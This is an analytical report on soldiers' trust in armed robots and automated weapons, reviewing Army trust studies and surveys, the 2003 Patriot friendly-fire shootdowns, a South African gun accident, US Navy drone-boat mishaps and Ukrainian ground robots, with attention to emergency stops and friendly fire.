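*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports on an experiment with a platoon of soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. The soldiers controlled armed robotic vehicles from inside modified armoured vehicles. Four robot crews took part in live firing, which was scored out of 700. Three scored 600, 684 and 685. The fourth, the least experienced, scored 299 because it was slow to identify and hit targets.

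The soldiers shot well with vehicles they did not trust. They rated their agreement with statements about the robot on a scale from 1 (very low) to 7, with 4 as neutral.

| Quality of the robotic vehicle | Operators' average | Gunners' average |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Safe | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Trustworthy | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Autonomous capability | 1.43 | 2.00 |

In reviews after the exercises, soldiers said they worried about safety and reliability. The equipment was new to them, and Brewer and colleagues think it may not have made clear what had gone wrong when it failed. Operators rated their trust in the cameras and other systems that showed them their surroundings at an average of 26 out of 100, compared with 51 for gunners. Operators who distrust these systems have good reason to doubt that the robot's path is clear of friendly soldiers.

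The crews did many tasks by hand, even after substantial training. Some of this was sensible, because the autonomous driving had technical faults and a speed limit that was partly for safety. The limit reduced the harm the robot could do but also made autonomous driving less useful, so soldiers had less reason to try it. By driving manually, they avoided the faults but did not learn whether the software was improving, which is how the disuse loop begins. Their high scores therefore reflect their own skill more than the robot's autonomy.

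Only eight soldiers trained as operators or gunners for the robots, which would be four of each if every crew had one operator and one gunner. But the averages of 1.57 and 3.67 cannot come from four whole-number ratings, because an average of four would end in .00, .25, .50 or .75. They fit seven answers from operators and six from gunners, which suggests that some soldiers answered twice or changed roles. If operators gave seven ratings for trustworthiness, the reported spread implies that five were 1, the lowest possible, and the others were 2 and 4. The operators' distrust was strong and widely shared, but it came from a handful of people and concerned an early prototype.

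Brewer and colleagues also analysed what crews said to each other in four of the runs. Words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", made up 6% to 8% of the conversation in most runs, but only about 4% in the run with the lowest score. The researchers suggest that such words could indicate how well a team is working. But a crew that is slow to find targets has less to describe, so the lower share may just reflect the low score.

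### Whether distrust spreads within a crew

The gunners at Fort Carson rated the robot's autonomous driving poorly although they had never used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced them. This is plausible, since the TIP model also assumes that people revise their trust after hearing from a teammate. This kind of influence could help a crew, because a gunner would learn about a fault without experiencing it. But it could also make a whole crew distrust a robot because one member had a bad experience with it.

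The ratings fit other explanations at least as well. The gunner worked alongside the operator and could have seen for himself when the robot stalled or moved slowly. He also may not have been expressing distrust, because the statement concerned autonomous capability, and a gunner who watched his operator drive by hand all day could reasonably conclude that the robot had little. The gunners' average ratings for safety and trustworthiness were about twice the operators', and they should have been closer if distrust had passed freely between operators and gunners.

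A separate questionnaire about the live firing showed that people with little contact with the robots could be the most doubtful. The crews of the command vehicles hardly dealt with the robots' driving or weapons during the gunnery, yet their average ratings were 2.15 and 2.66 out of 5, compared with 2.97 and 3.34 for the robots' own operators and gunners. They may have picked up other people's complaints, or given low marks because the exercise left them little to do. To find out whether distrust spreads, researchers would have to question crew members separately before and after they talk to each other, and study many more than four crews.

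### The CaTE studies

*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger research programme sponsored by CaTE, the centre whose guidebook covers operators' trust in autonomous weapons. An Army laboratory collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events, ranging from a tabletop war game in which 13 soldiers planned attacks with imaginary robots to live firing with real ones. The main weapons were drones that drop munitions and four-legged robots that carry a gun.

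The researchers used what they learned at one event in the next. For example, 26 soldiers used a simulated drone and a simulated quadruped in a virtual environment that included mistakes operators and machines had made in the war game and in mock battles. The researchers also spent a month with one unit, from before its training on the new equipment until after the mock battles, and fixed cameras and microphones to the soldiers' uniforms. Unlike a questionnaire, such recordings could show what soldiers do when a robot behaves strangely. The team was still analysing the recordings when it published.

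At the live-fire event, 18 soldiers used drones to drop training rounds on fixed targets. The researchers had divided them into three groups whose drones succeeded to different degrees. This comparison might have shown how trust follows performance, but the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. Six other soldiers trained with the armed quadruped and were due to fire live rounds at fixed targets. The quadruped malfunctioned, and only four of them managed to zero the weapon (adjust the sights so that rounds land where the gunner aims) and complete a round of practice.

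Soldiers who saw this had good reason not to rely on the machines, but a robot that breaks before it can shoot gives them little evidence about whether it would shoot at them. The questionnaire that the laboratory developed for these studies may help to separate distrust of a robot because it is unreliable from distrust because it is dangerous.

Ordinary questionnaires about automation seemed too general for weapons, so the researchers wrote their own with advice from experienced soldiers at West Point. Their questionnaire asked soldiers to compare the machine with a "battle buddy", the comrade a soldier pairs up with, in tasks such as staying hidden, giving covering fire and avoiding friendly fire. They then used factor analysis to find groups of questions that people tended to answer in related ways. One group concerned whether the machine followed the mission plan and worked properly,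 another concerned negligence or danger, and a third compared the machine with a soldier.

If negligence or danger really is a separate factor, a single trust score can mislead a commander. A squad might believe that its robot will reach the house and hit the target but is careless about who is standing nearby. Averaging the two beliefs would give a moderate score, the same as for a harmless robot that often breaks down, even though the first robot needs a gun that locks reliably and the other needs repairs. A danger score would also be more useful for the stopping rule than a reliability score.

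Mezzacappa and colleagues doubt that this version of the questionnaire measures trust cleanly. A fourth group contained favourable statements about trust but ran opposite to the direction they expected. Some questions were confusing, and some asked two things at once. For instance, a soldier who thinks a robot is accurate but slow cannot give one clear answer about whether it is fast and accurate.

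Another reason for caution is that the danger factor might partly reflect how the questions were worded. In many questionnaires, negatively worded questions form a group of their own because people respond to the wording. The answers came from 67 soldiers at three events, a small sample for identifying four factors, even if some soldiers filled in the questionnaire several times. The researchers plan to revise the questionnaire. A better version would include both favourable and unfavourable statements about danger, to test whether the answers still group together.

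### What soldiers want from an armed robot

The same laboratory also asked soldiers what they wanted from such weapons. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) summarises four questionnaires that soldiers, most of them American, answered between December 2023 and September 2024, some after exercises and others online.

| Subject of the questionnaire | Respondents |
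|---|---|
| Opinions and advice on fully autonomous lethal weapons, in their own words | 88 |
| Agreement with statements about robots on the battlefield, armed or not | 140 |
| How confident an AI should be before a soldier acts on its report | 22 |
| The same question under weapons tight and weapons free | 10 |

Soldiers generally encouraged the development of lethal autonomous weapons and expected them to make units more lethal and more likely to survive. They did not regard the weapons as battle buddies, teammates or substitutes for human fighters. Some respondents would never use one, some would accept one if a person gave permission or pulled the trigger, and some would let the AI identify and attack targets itself. Respondents were more comfortable with AI that only searched for targets.

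Soldiers wanted commanders and operators to be able to control the weapon at every stage of an attack, and especially to have emergency stops to prevent friendly fire. Mezzacappa (2025), in *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*, presented more of their advice at a conference, including one soldier's comment, "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me". Soldiers most often asked for a weapon that was simple and reliable and did not slow the unit down. They also asked for kill switches, self-destruct mechanisms and displays of the system's status.

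Some of these wishes conflict. A self-destruct charge would keep a robot out of enemy hands, but the squad would have to walk beside an explosive that a fault or a hostile signal might set off. Soldiers wanted control over when the weapon kills, but did not want that control to be a burden, as it would be if they had to approve every shot. They also doubted that voice commands would work in the chaos of battle, so a robot that could be stopped only by voice would not satisfy them.

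Respondents expected to have to stay close to the machine and watch it more carefully to make sure it was working, which would undo much of its purpose. *Warfighter Systems Integration of Robotic Combat Vehicle Controllers* (Cheng, 2025) quotes Christine Wormuth, then secretary of the Army, on the goal of having robots rather than soldiers make first contact with the enemy. A soldier who follows a robot closely enough to watch its barrel is also near that first contact, within range of the robot's gun, and too busy to watch for the enemy. A dependable radio stop and a clear display of where the gun is pointing could let him stand further back, but only once he trusts them.

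Most respondents thought a company (roughly 100 to 200 soldiers) or a larger formation should hold these weapons and lend them to platoons when needed. This would put experienced people in charge of them, but a squad might receive an unfamiliar robot shortly before an attack and have little chance to learn which of its movements are normal.

In their own words, soldiers asked for at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from enemy. Some wanted 100% accuracy for friendly forces and civilians, with no chance of friendly fire, although no test can establish that the chance is zero.

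The 22 soldiers who answered with percentages seemed less strict. They wanted the AI to report at least 60% confidence before they acted, and on average 70% to 80%. Even if the AI's confidence is accurate, one in four identifications made at 75% confidence would be wrong. But the questionnaire covered every stage from finding a target to attacking it, so a soldier who said he would act at 70% might only have meant that he would look more closely. Ten people are too few to show whether soldiers would demand more certainty under weapons tight than under weapons free.

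Mezzacappa and colleagues acknowledge that their survey questions did not distinguish clearly enough between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons, and that many answers were speculation about machines the respondents had never used. Soldiers seemed aware of the second problem. They wanted direct experience with a weapon in difficult conditions or, failing that, reports from soldiers who had it. They also wanted the weapon's record of successes and failures in similar missions, and test results from people with no stake in the product.

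Soldiers can also misjudge equipment they have used. Cheng had 20 soldiers try different controllers for a robotic combat vehicle in a simulator. The gunnery task was to hit 20 targets that appeared one at a time. The soldiers preferred one controller but hit the targets faster with another, though they fired about as many rounds with both. An army that chose a stop switch by asking soldiers which one they liked could make the same mistake, so it should also time how quickly they stop the gun with each.

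### Ground controllers, cadets and officers

Soldiers have long relied on armed aircraft that they do not control. In *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies* (2019), Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider reported on several hundred American ground controllers and observers, who direct air strikes, often close to their own troops. The group preferred crewed aircraft to drones, especially when friendly troops were under fire. The drones also had human pilots, who flew them from a distant base.

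The preference therefore cannot come only from a dislike of letting machines decide. A pilot overhead shares some of the danger faced by the soldiers below, so he may seem more committed to them, a quality similar to benevolence in Mayer and colleagues' theory. He may also see more, or answer the radio sooner. The squad in the village has a similar relationship with its operator, who is miles away, and may trust this gunner less than if he were behind the wall with them. Soldiers in the experiment by Ortiz and colleagues readily accepted a remote gunner, but he was a teammate they knew and nobody was in danger.

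Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt surveyed nearly 1,000 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2019 and published the results in 2020. The trainees were more willing to serve alongside robots under human control than alongside robots that could decide on their own to use force. Most had not yet served with either kind, so their answers describe expectations that new robots will have to overcome.

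Paul Lushenko surveyed more senior people, officers at American war colleges, in 2023 and found that they could support AI-enabled weapons without fully trusting them. An officer may think his country needs such weapons because its enemies will have them. If so, headquarters could buy robots that soldiers at the front do not use, and a survey that asked only about support would not predict this. No survey of this kind has yet followed the same soldiers from their first opinion of an armed robot through months of working beside it.

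### CODiAQ

American special operations troops may soon provide some of the missing experience. Skyborne Technologies (2026) announced on 11 May that the Department of War had given a limited safety release to CODiAQ, the company's armed four-legged robot, which US forces are testing. Army testers had examined the robot's safety at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. The release allows operational tests and combat evaluations of the robot with US Special Operations Command and an allied country.

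The $6.5 million contract covers 14 robots, 28 interchangeable weapon payloads and two years of maintenance. Skyborne Technologies says the robot weighs 66 kilograms with a loaded weapon and runs for two and a quarter hours. If it froze in a doorway, it would be hard for one soldier to drag out of the way. The robot can use AI targeting software, but the company describes its use as human-supervised and says an operator remains in the loop.

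The government's programme manager said in the announcement that troops would receive the robots and live-fire training in October 2026. As of early December, neither the company nor the military appears to have published any results. *Armed robotic quadruped to undergo special operations evaluations* (Taylor, 2026) attributes the account of the safety tests to the company. The announcement omits how many rounds the testers fired, what faults they found and how quickly the gun stopped.

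A limited release means that officials considered the robot safe enough for these evaluations, but it gives soldiers no estimate of how often the gun will move without a command. The Wingman team published a run-by-run record of faults, including a gun that failed to stop firing. A similar log from the CODiAQ training would help the units that receive the robot next.

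## Accident investigations: weapons that fired on their own side and vehicles that would not obey

The Wingman gun kept firing after its gunner released the safety switch, but it hurt nobody because range rules kept people out of its way. Pilots over Iraq in 2003 had no such protection from the US Army's Patriot missile batteries, which shot down two aircraft from their own side within two weeks, killing three people. In the same two weeks, an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his jet.

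A Patriot battery has a radar, a control cabin and several missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system from the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, calls its software "brittle" in that setting, meaning that it copes badly with unusual or ambiguous cases.

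In Iraq, the batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They were not generally assigned to defend against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

### The British Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornado bombers were returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

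The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent the coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The airmen had checked that their transponder's switches were in the right position, but did not know the transponder was faulty.

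The inquiry considered a failed power supply the most likely fault, and found that some such failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. There was a procedure for aircraft without a working transponder, but a crew could use it only if they knew about the failure. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power might not have answered that signal either.

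Patriot's software identified anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria covered missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been based on the missiles Iraq actually had. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles. If so, every symbol for one on a Patriot screen was a false alarm.

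The crew had little chance of finding this out. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the air traffic would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

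The American investigation put more weight on the transponder. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the investigation found no negligence by the crew and that nobody faced discipline. The British explanation is more useful for preventing another accident, because transponders will sometimes fail, and a battery then needs another way to recognise friendly aircraft.

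In an MIT thesis on the accident, McCarthy includes a safety requirement that the system's operators be able to end an engagement already under way. Patriot crews could already abort a missile in flight, but this crew had no reason to because they believed the missile was about to save their lives.

### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second check before any battery fired. They had the batteries leave the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

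On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18 jets were flying back from central Iraq to their aircraft carrier. Patriot screens showed a ballistic missile. By Hawley's account, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Its missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the jets.

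Because Patriot was in automatic mode, the order to arm was also an order to fire. Hawley writes that the tactical director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considered the recommendation unwarranted and a case of hindsight bias.

Accounts differ on what the radar had detected. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. In that version, one battery mistook the jet for a missile and told headquarters, which agreed. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and decided that the supposed missile was heading for it and the unit it was defending. The batteries and headquarters grew more confident from each other's reports, and headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles.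 Hawley writes instead that electromagnetic interference had produced a track where there was no missile. The Patriot missile's own seeker then searched for a target near that track and found the jet.

The remedy depends on which account is right. Checking the target's speed might have exposed the mistake if the radar was tracking the jet, but if the track was false, its recorded speed might have looked like a missile's.

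In either case, the second battery's report was weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose headquarters had put the chance of a real missile at 10% after the first report. An independent second report that was ten times as likely if the missile was real than if it was not would raise the chance to 53%. But if both radars were prone to the same error, they would agree whether or not the missile was real, and the chance would stay at 10%.

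Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, adds details from unnamed Army sources and from his own time with the battalion before the invasion. He repeatedly saw false missiles appear on its screens in Kuwait, and once watched a contractor burst in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly fired at a Navy F/A-18. An internal Army report found that a battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks before the war and that nobody had told the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines.

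Riggs's sources said that the crew could have called up data showing whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone checked. About 100 miles further south, another battery's screen then labelled the second F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. That crew had orders to launch, but they had more time, and they examined the flight data first and held their fire.

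This disobedience probably saved a pilot, and it is evidence for letting people question an order to fire. It is less useful to someone designing a machine that could refuse orders, because Patriot's own software had mislabelled the target. The officers could correct the error because they did not treat the software's label as final.

The next day, the battery that had shot down White's jet lost contact with headquarters while its screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not shoot. Riggs's sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft. Within a day, the officers had gone from trusting the screen too much to ignoring it, and this time they were apparently right. If one of the 15 had been a real missile, they would have had no good way to identify it.

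### The pilot who fired on a Patriot radar

On 24 March, the day after news of the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. Fox News, citing a Central Command statement, reported that the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but caused no American casualties. Patriot crews had trained to fear such missiles, but if Iraq fired none, the only ones they faced came from their own side.

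Other pilots had responded less violently. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes a history of the air campaign by Lambeth, who wrote that some aircrews dropped chaff (strips that confuse radar), turned sharply and called the radar control aircraft to get the Patriot to break its lock. A pilot who wanted to stop the battery therefore had to ask a third party to find and persuade its crew, which would have seemed too slow if he expected a missile within seconds.

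StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) gives another reason why a call might have failed. It reports, without citing a source, that the Patriot crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launchers on automatic. That would explain why no soldier was hurt, and it would mean that nobody was at the controls to receive a request to stop.

The incident resembles a security dilemma because the pilot could not tell whether the battery was about to fire or only tracking him. After the Tornado shootdown, he had good reason to assume it would fire. UPI (2003) reported that avoiding Patriots was also one of White's main concerns in his last e-mail home, so fear of the batteries had spread beyond the pilots they had endangered.

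### How crews came to trust the system

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defence, called Patriot's performance against missiles a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight definite successes and one probable. But there were 41,000 coalition flights in the same month. If Patriot had correctly classified every real missile and misclassified only one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile, it would have reported nine real missiles and 41 false ones, so fewer than one report in five would have been correct.

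The board concluded that a largely automatic system and crews trained to trust it were suited to a heavy missile attack, where most of what appears on the screen is hostile, but badly suited to Iraq. It recommended giving operators more control and repairing the encrypted friend-or-foe identification system, which had already performed poorly in many exercises.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes how this trust developed. Tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but operators' training did not cover this. After the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriots appeared to do well against Iraqi missiles, the units' culture began to emphasise "trusting the system without question". Crews practised fixed drills more than judgment, and the Army put inexperienced people in key posts. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes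 Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' skill at keeping track of aircraft.

Testing before the war could not have justified so much trust. *Developing AI Trust* (2024) puts the testing at a few attempts to intercept aircraft, tens of passes by real aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. Even 500 simulated flights without a mistake would show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate was below about 0.6%. At that rate, 41,000 flights could produce nearly 250 mistakes.

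*Developing AI Trust* also argues that in both shootdowns the operators had time to examine the track and either cancel the launch or destroy the missile in flight. The British findings support this for the Tornado. The evidence is weaker for the F/A-18, because Riggs's sources describe a launch within seconds of the order.

More practice at questioning what the screen showed might have helped, but staying alert is also hard. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise a highly automated weapon under these conditions. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even with someone at the controls.

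After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, contained the weapon so strictly that it nearly disabled it. It withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required specific permission for each shot. A ballistic missile often arrives too soon for that. No Patriot fired again in that campaign. By luck, no more missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the restriction would have done. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar limits were still in place. By then trainees learned to question the system's classifications, but courses were not much longer, and mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests.

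The same underlying error has occurred with weapons other than Patriot. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile from Yemen's Houthi movement. Both crew members ejected safely.

### First reports and later explanations

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during a live-fire exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa. The gun was a twin-barrelled Oerlikon that either a computer or its crew could aim. Early press reports described a computerised weapon that swung round and fired until its magazines were empty while an officer tried to shut it down. Later accounts described a gun in manual mode that jammed, swung sideways and fired a short burst along the line of neighbouring guns. An official inquiry blamed a mechanical failure involving a sheared pin. An engineer who had seen guns of this type swing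 out of control in trials in the 1990s doubted that the cause was purely mechanical.

Each of the gun's two barrels fires about 550 rounds a minute, so together they fire about 18 a second. If the gun emptied 500 rounds, it fired for nearly half a minute, and a working emergency stop could have saved lives. If it fired 20, the burst lasted about a second, too short for anyone to reach a switch. In either case, a metal stop strong enough to keep the barrels from turning towards the next gun would have protected the people there.

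An Army official's remark in 2008 about a moving gun on an armed SWORDS robot soon became a story that the robots had aimed at American soldiers in Iraq and been sent home. The manufacturer and Army officials corrected this. The robots had stayed in Iraq, and the three known movements without a command had happened in tests before the Army certified the robots as safe in 2006. One involved a loose wire, another a broken solder joint, and the third a motor that overheated on a steep slope. The manufacturer had since duplicated the wiring and connections.

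The rumour was right that the machines had moved without orders, but wrong about where this happened and how dangerous it was. The correction does not settle everything. At least one movement, the one on the slope, seems to have involved the vehicle and not its gun, which does not match the official's description. The company also had a reason to play down the problem, since it had robots to sell. For soldiers deciding whether to work beside a SWORDS robot, the most useful part of the correction was the list of faults and repairs, because they could ask someone to check it, unlike the label "urban legend".

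People still tend to blame automated weapons early. In early March 2026, during the conflict with Iran, friendly fire brought down three American F-15E jets over Kuwait. All six Americans aboard ejected safely. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported a general consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible, though it also mentioned a report blaming a fighter. According to Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, later evidence pointed to a Kuwaiti pilot who may have fired three missiles while responding to what might have been Iranian drones. Officials had not confirmed this account when Ryan wrote. If it is correct, a human pilot shot down the jets, and tighter limits on Patriot batteries would not have protected the crews.

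The cause of an F-16 crash off Oman is still undetermined. i24NEWS's *US military examines possible friendly fire in F-16 crash off Oman* (2026) reported on 6 December that the pilot had ejected and been rescued, and that American officials were considering friendly fire as the cause. Stephen N R's *Iranian missile or friendly fire* (2026) noted that other reports attributed the loss to an Iranian missile. It is too early to count the crash as an accident with an automated weapon.

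### Drone boats off California

The US Navy had three accidents or near-accidents with uncrewed boats over three months in 2025. The boats were in trials, and none is known to have carried live weapons, but the Navy wanted such boats for combat.

In May, boats running software from the defence company Anduril rejected commands during an exercise. Their fail-safe left them idling, which made them a hazard to other vessels. According to machine-written summaries of press coverage in OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat*, the Navy warned of extreme risk and possible loss of life if the problems continued. The summaries do not establish how close the boats came to hitting anyone.

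It is sensible for a boat to reject a faulty command and to idle when it has no valid orders, but doing both in shared water was dangerous. Boats that run the same software can also fail together, so a designer has to consider a whole group drifting in the same channel, even after checking that one idle boat is safe. A boat in its safe state needs a way for someone to move it, or at least a light or radio signal to warn others that it has stopped.

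The accident on 23 June began with the opposite problem, an engine that started when it should have stayed off. Support boats were towing uncrewed ones out of Channel Islands Harbor, with the drones' engines in neutral and their autonomy switched off. One drone, running software from L3Harris, suddenly accelerated. Its software required it to stay 80 metres from every other object, but it was still tied to the boat towing it. The fullest account is in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026) quotes at length.

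The drone sped up and slowed down, then swerved from side to side in front of the towboat. The captain had no controls that could stop it. His boat capsized and threw him into the water, and the drone turned and came back towards the boat at speed. Another captain steered his own boat between the drone and the man in the water, and a third boat pulled him out. The emergency lasted three minutes, and he escaped without serious injury.

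DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quoted a statement in which the Navy blamed an "inadvertent command" for starting the engine. The Navy did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it. According to Manson, safety investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock meant to keep the boat out of autonomous mode. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company. A source told Reuters that software failures had also contributed, including poor communication between the boat's own systems and the autonomy software.

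A design fault made the operator's slip dangerous. One mistaken message could remove the lock from a boat tied to a crewed vessel, and the man in most danger could not put the lock back. After the accident, engineers added a physical button to block such commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. The display would reassure a towboat captain only if it showed what the engine could actually do, not just the mode the software had recorded. The button also has a drawback if someone has to go alongside the boat to press it before the boat can operate by itself.

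In July, a boat stalled during another test. While officials tried to fix its software, a second uncrewed boat hit its starboard side at speed, rode over the deck and landed back in the water. Nobody was aboard either boat. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the stalled boat from the video as a Corsair, made by Saronic, and the other as a GARC, made by BlackSea, whose boats were also involved in the June incident.

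Reuters' source again blamed a mixture of software failure and human error. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment, and no detailed public finding explains why the second boat kept going. It may have failed to detect the stalled boat, or detected it and not responded, and these faults need different repairs. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, but the Pentagon did not explain why.

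### What a better stop could have changed

| Accident | Could anyone have stopped the machine? | What might have prevented the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | The crew could, but saw no reason to | Narrower missile criteria and contact with headquarters |
| F/A-18 | Only in the seconds after the order | Separate orders to get ready and to fire |
| F-16 and Patriot radar | The pilot could do so only indirectly or by force | A quick way for pilots to reach the battery |
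| South African gun | Perhaps, if it fired for half a minute | Strong metal stops on the turret |
| Boats in May | They had already stopped | A safe state suited to busy water |
| Towed boat in June | Not the captain beside it | A lock that one message could not open |
| Collision in July | One boat had stopped, but the other had not | Reliable detection of stationary boats |

A faster stop would clearly have helped only if the South African gun fired for as long as the first reports claimed. The captain in June had minutes to act, but he needed a switch within reach. Even an instant stop would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down were sure they were under attack and needed a reason to doubt their screen.

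Stopping created the hazard in May, and in July it created the obstacle that the moving boat hit. Stopping the moving boat could still have prevented the July collision, though a person might have been too slow to do it. At 30 knots, a boat travels 77 metres in the five seconds someone might take to notice the danger and act. An automatic stop triggered by the boat's own sensors would be quicker, provided the sensors detected the obstacle.

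In several cases, the people who knew most about the danger had no control over the machine. The Tornado's crew and the F-16 pilot knew they were friendly, and the towboat captain could see exactly what the drone was doing. This supports giving a stop control to people close to the machine, but a pilot cannot have one for every battery he might fly over. A dependable signal identifying his aircraft as friendly would serve the same purpose, but the Tornado's signal failed and its crew had no warning.

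Accident reports cannot show how often such failures happen. In 2003, two of the eleven Patriot engagements by American units (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, so this was one hit per 20,500 flights. Neither figure gives a pilot's risk when flying past a battery, because nobody has published how many flights came within range. With only two events, the true rate per flight could plausibly lie anywhere between one in 170,000 and one in 5,700, assuming every flight carried the same independent risk.

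The harmless mistakes are even harder to count. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks, but none of the data recorders in the battalion that shot down White's jet was working. The public record does not include the number of hours the drone boats had run without trouble.

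## Systems in service: ground robots in Ukraine and automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

Ukraine publishes a count of how often its soldiers use ground robots, which the record of the American drone boats lacks. The robots carried out 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, according to defence ministry figures in Slovo i Dilo's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026). These were supply runs and evacuations, so the count is almost no help in judging how armed robots behave. Units also have a reason to report every success, because each one earns them points for buying equipment, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026).

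Ukraine does not appear to have published any count of friendly fire involving ground robots, and its figures for Russian robot losses are hard to reconcile. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports a Ukrainian count of more than 4,000 hit in 2026 alone, while the Ukrainian General Staff's tally since 2022 is only 3,213. Part of the gap may arise because a robot can survive a hit, or because two drone crews can claim the same one.

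The claim that Russian drones defeated 28 armed Ukrainian robots came from pro-Russian channels, according to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026). Ukrainian commanders had not confirmed the number or the outcome by 6 November. The popular Ukrainian claim that robots have cut casualties by up to 30% also needs caution, because War on the Rocks attributes the figure to a 2024 General Staff model that estimated what systematic use of robots could achieve.

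### Who drives, who fires and who stands nearby

In Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots taking the place of soldiers* (2026), commanders and a manufacturer describe how the armed robots work. The operator sets a sector, and the turret scans it for movement and heat. When the software detects something, it starts tracking and alerts the operator, who decides whether to fire. According to the article, a person makes that decision in order to avoid friendly fire. One operator can cover three or four sectors this way, but two alerts at once would divide the operator's attention just when he has to tell friend from enemy.

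With some grenade launchers, the operator decides on an area rather than on each target. Makar, who commands a robot company in the 3rd Assault Brigade, said that an operator can mark the boundaries of a wood, and that if infantry move there, the turret will "independently engage targets across that zone in a zigzag pattern". The operator's own side is safe only while its soldiers stay out of the wood. If a soldier got lost and entered it, there might be nobody to recognise him, because a grenade launcher can fire over cover at places its operator cannot see. Makar was describing what the software can do, and it is unclear how often units use it like this in combat.

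Operators usually sit far from the gun. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) reports that one robot held an intersection for 45 days with its operator about 10 kilometres away. The claim comes from the army corps that used the robot. In TechRadar's *UGVs are the new future of warfare*, a manager at DevDroid, which makes the robot, says that operators can sit 50 kilometres away and work in shifts.

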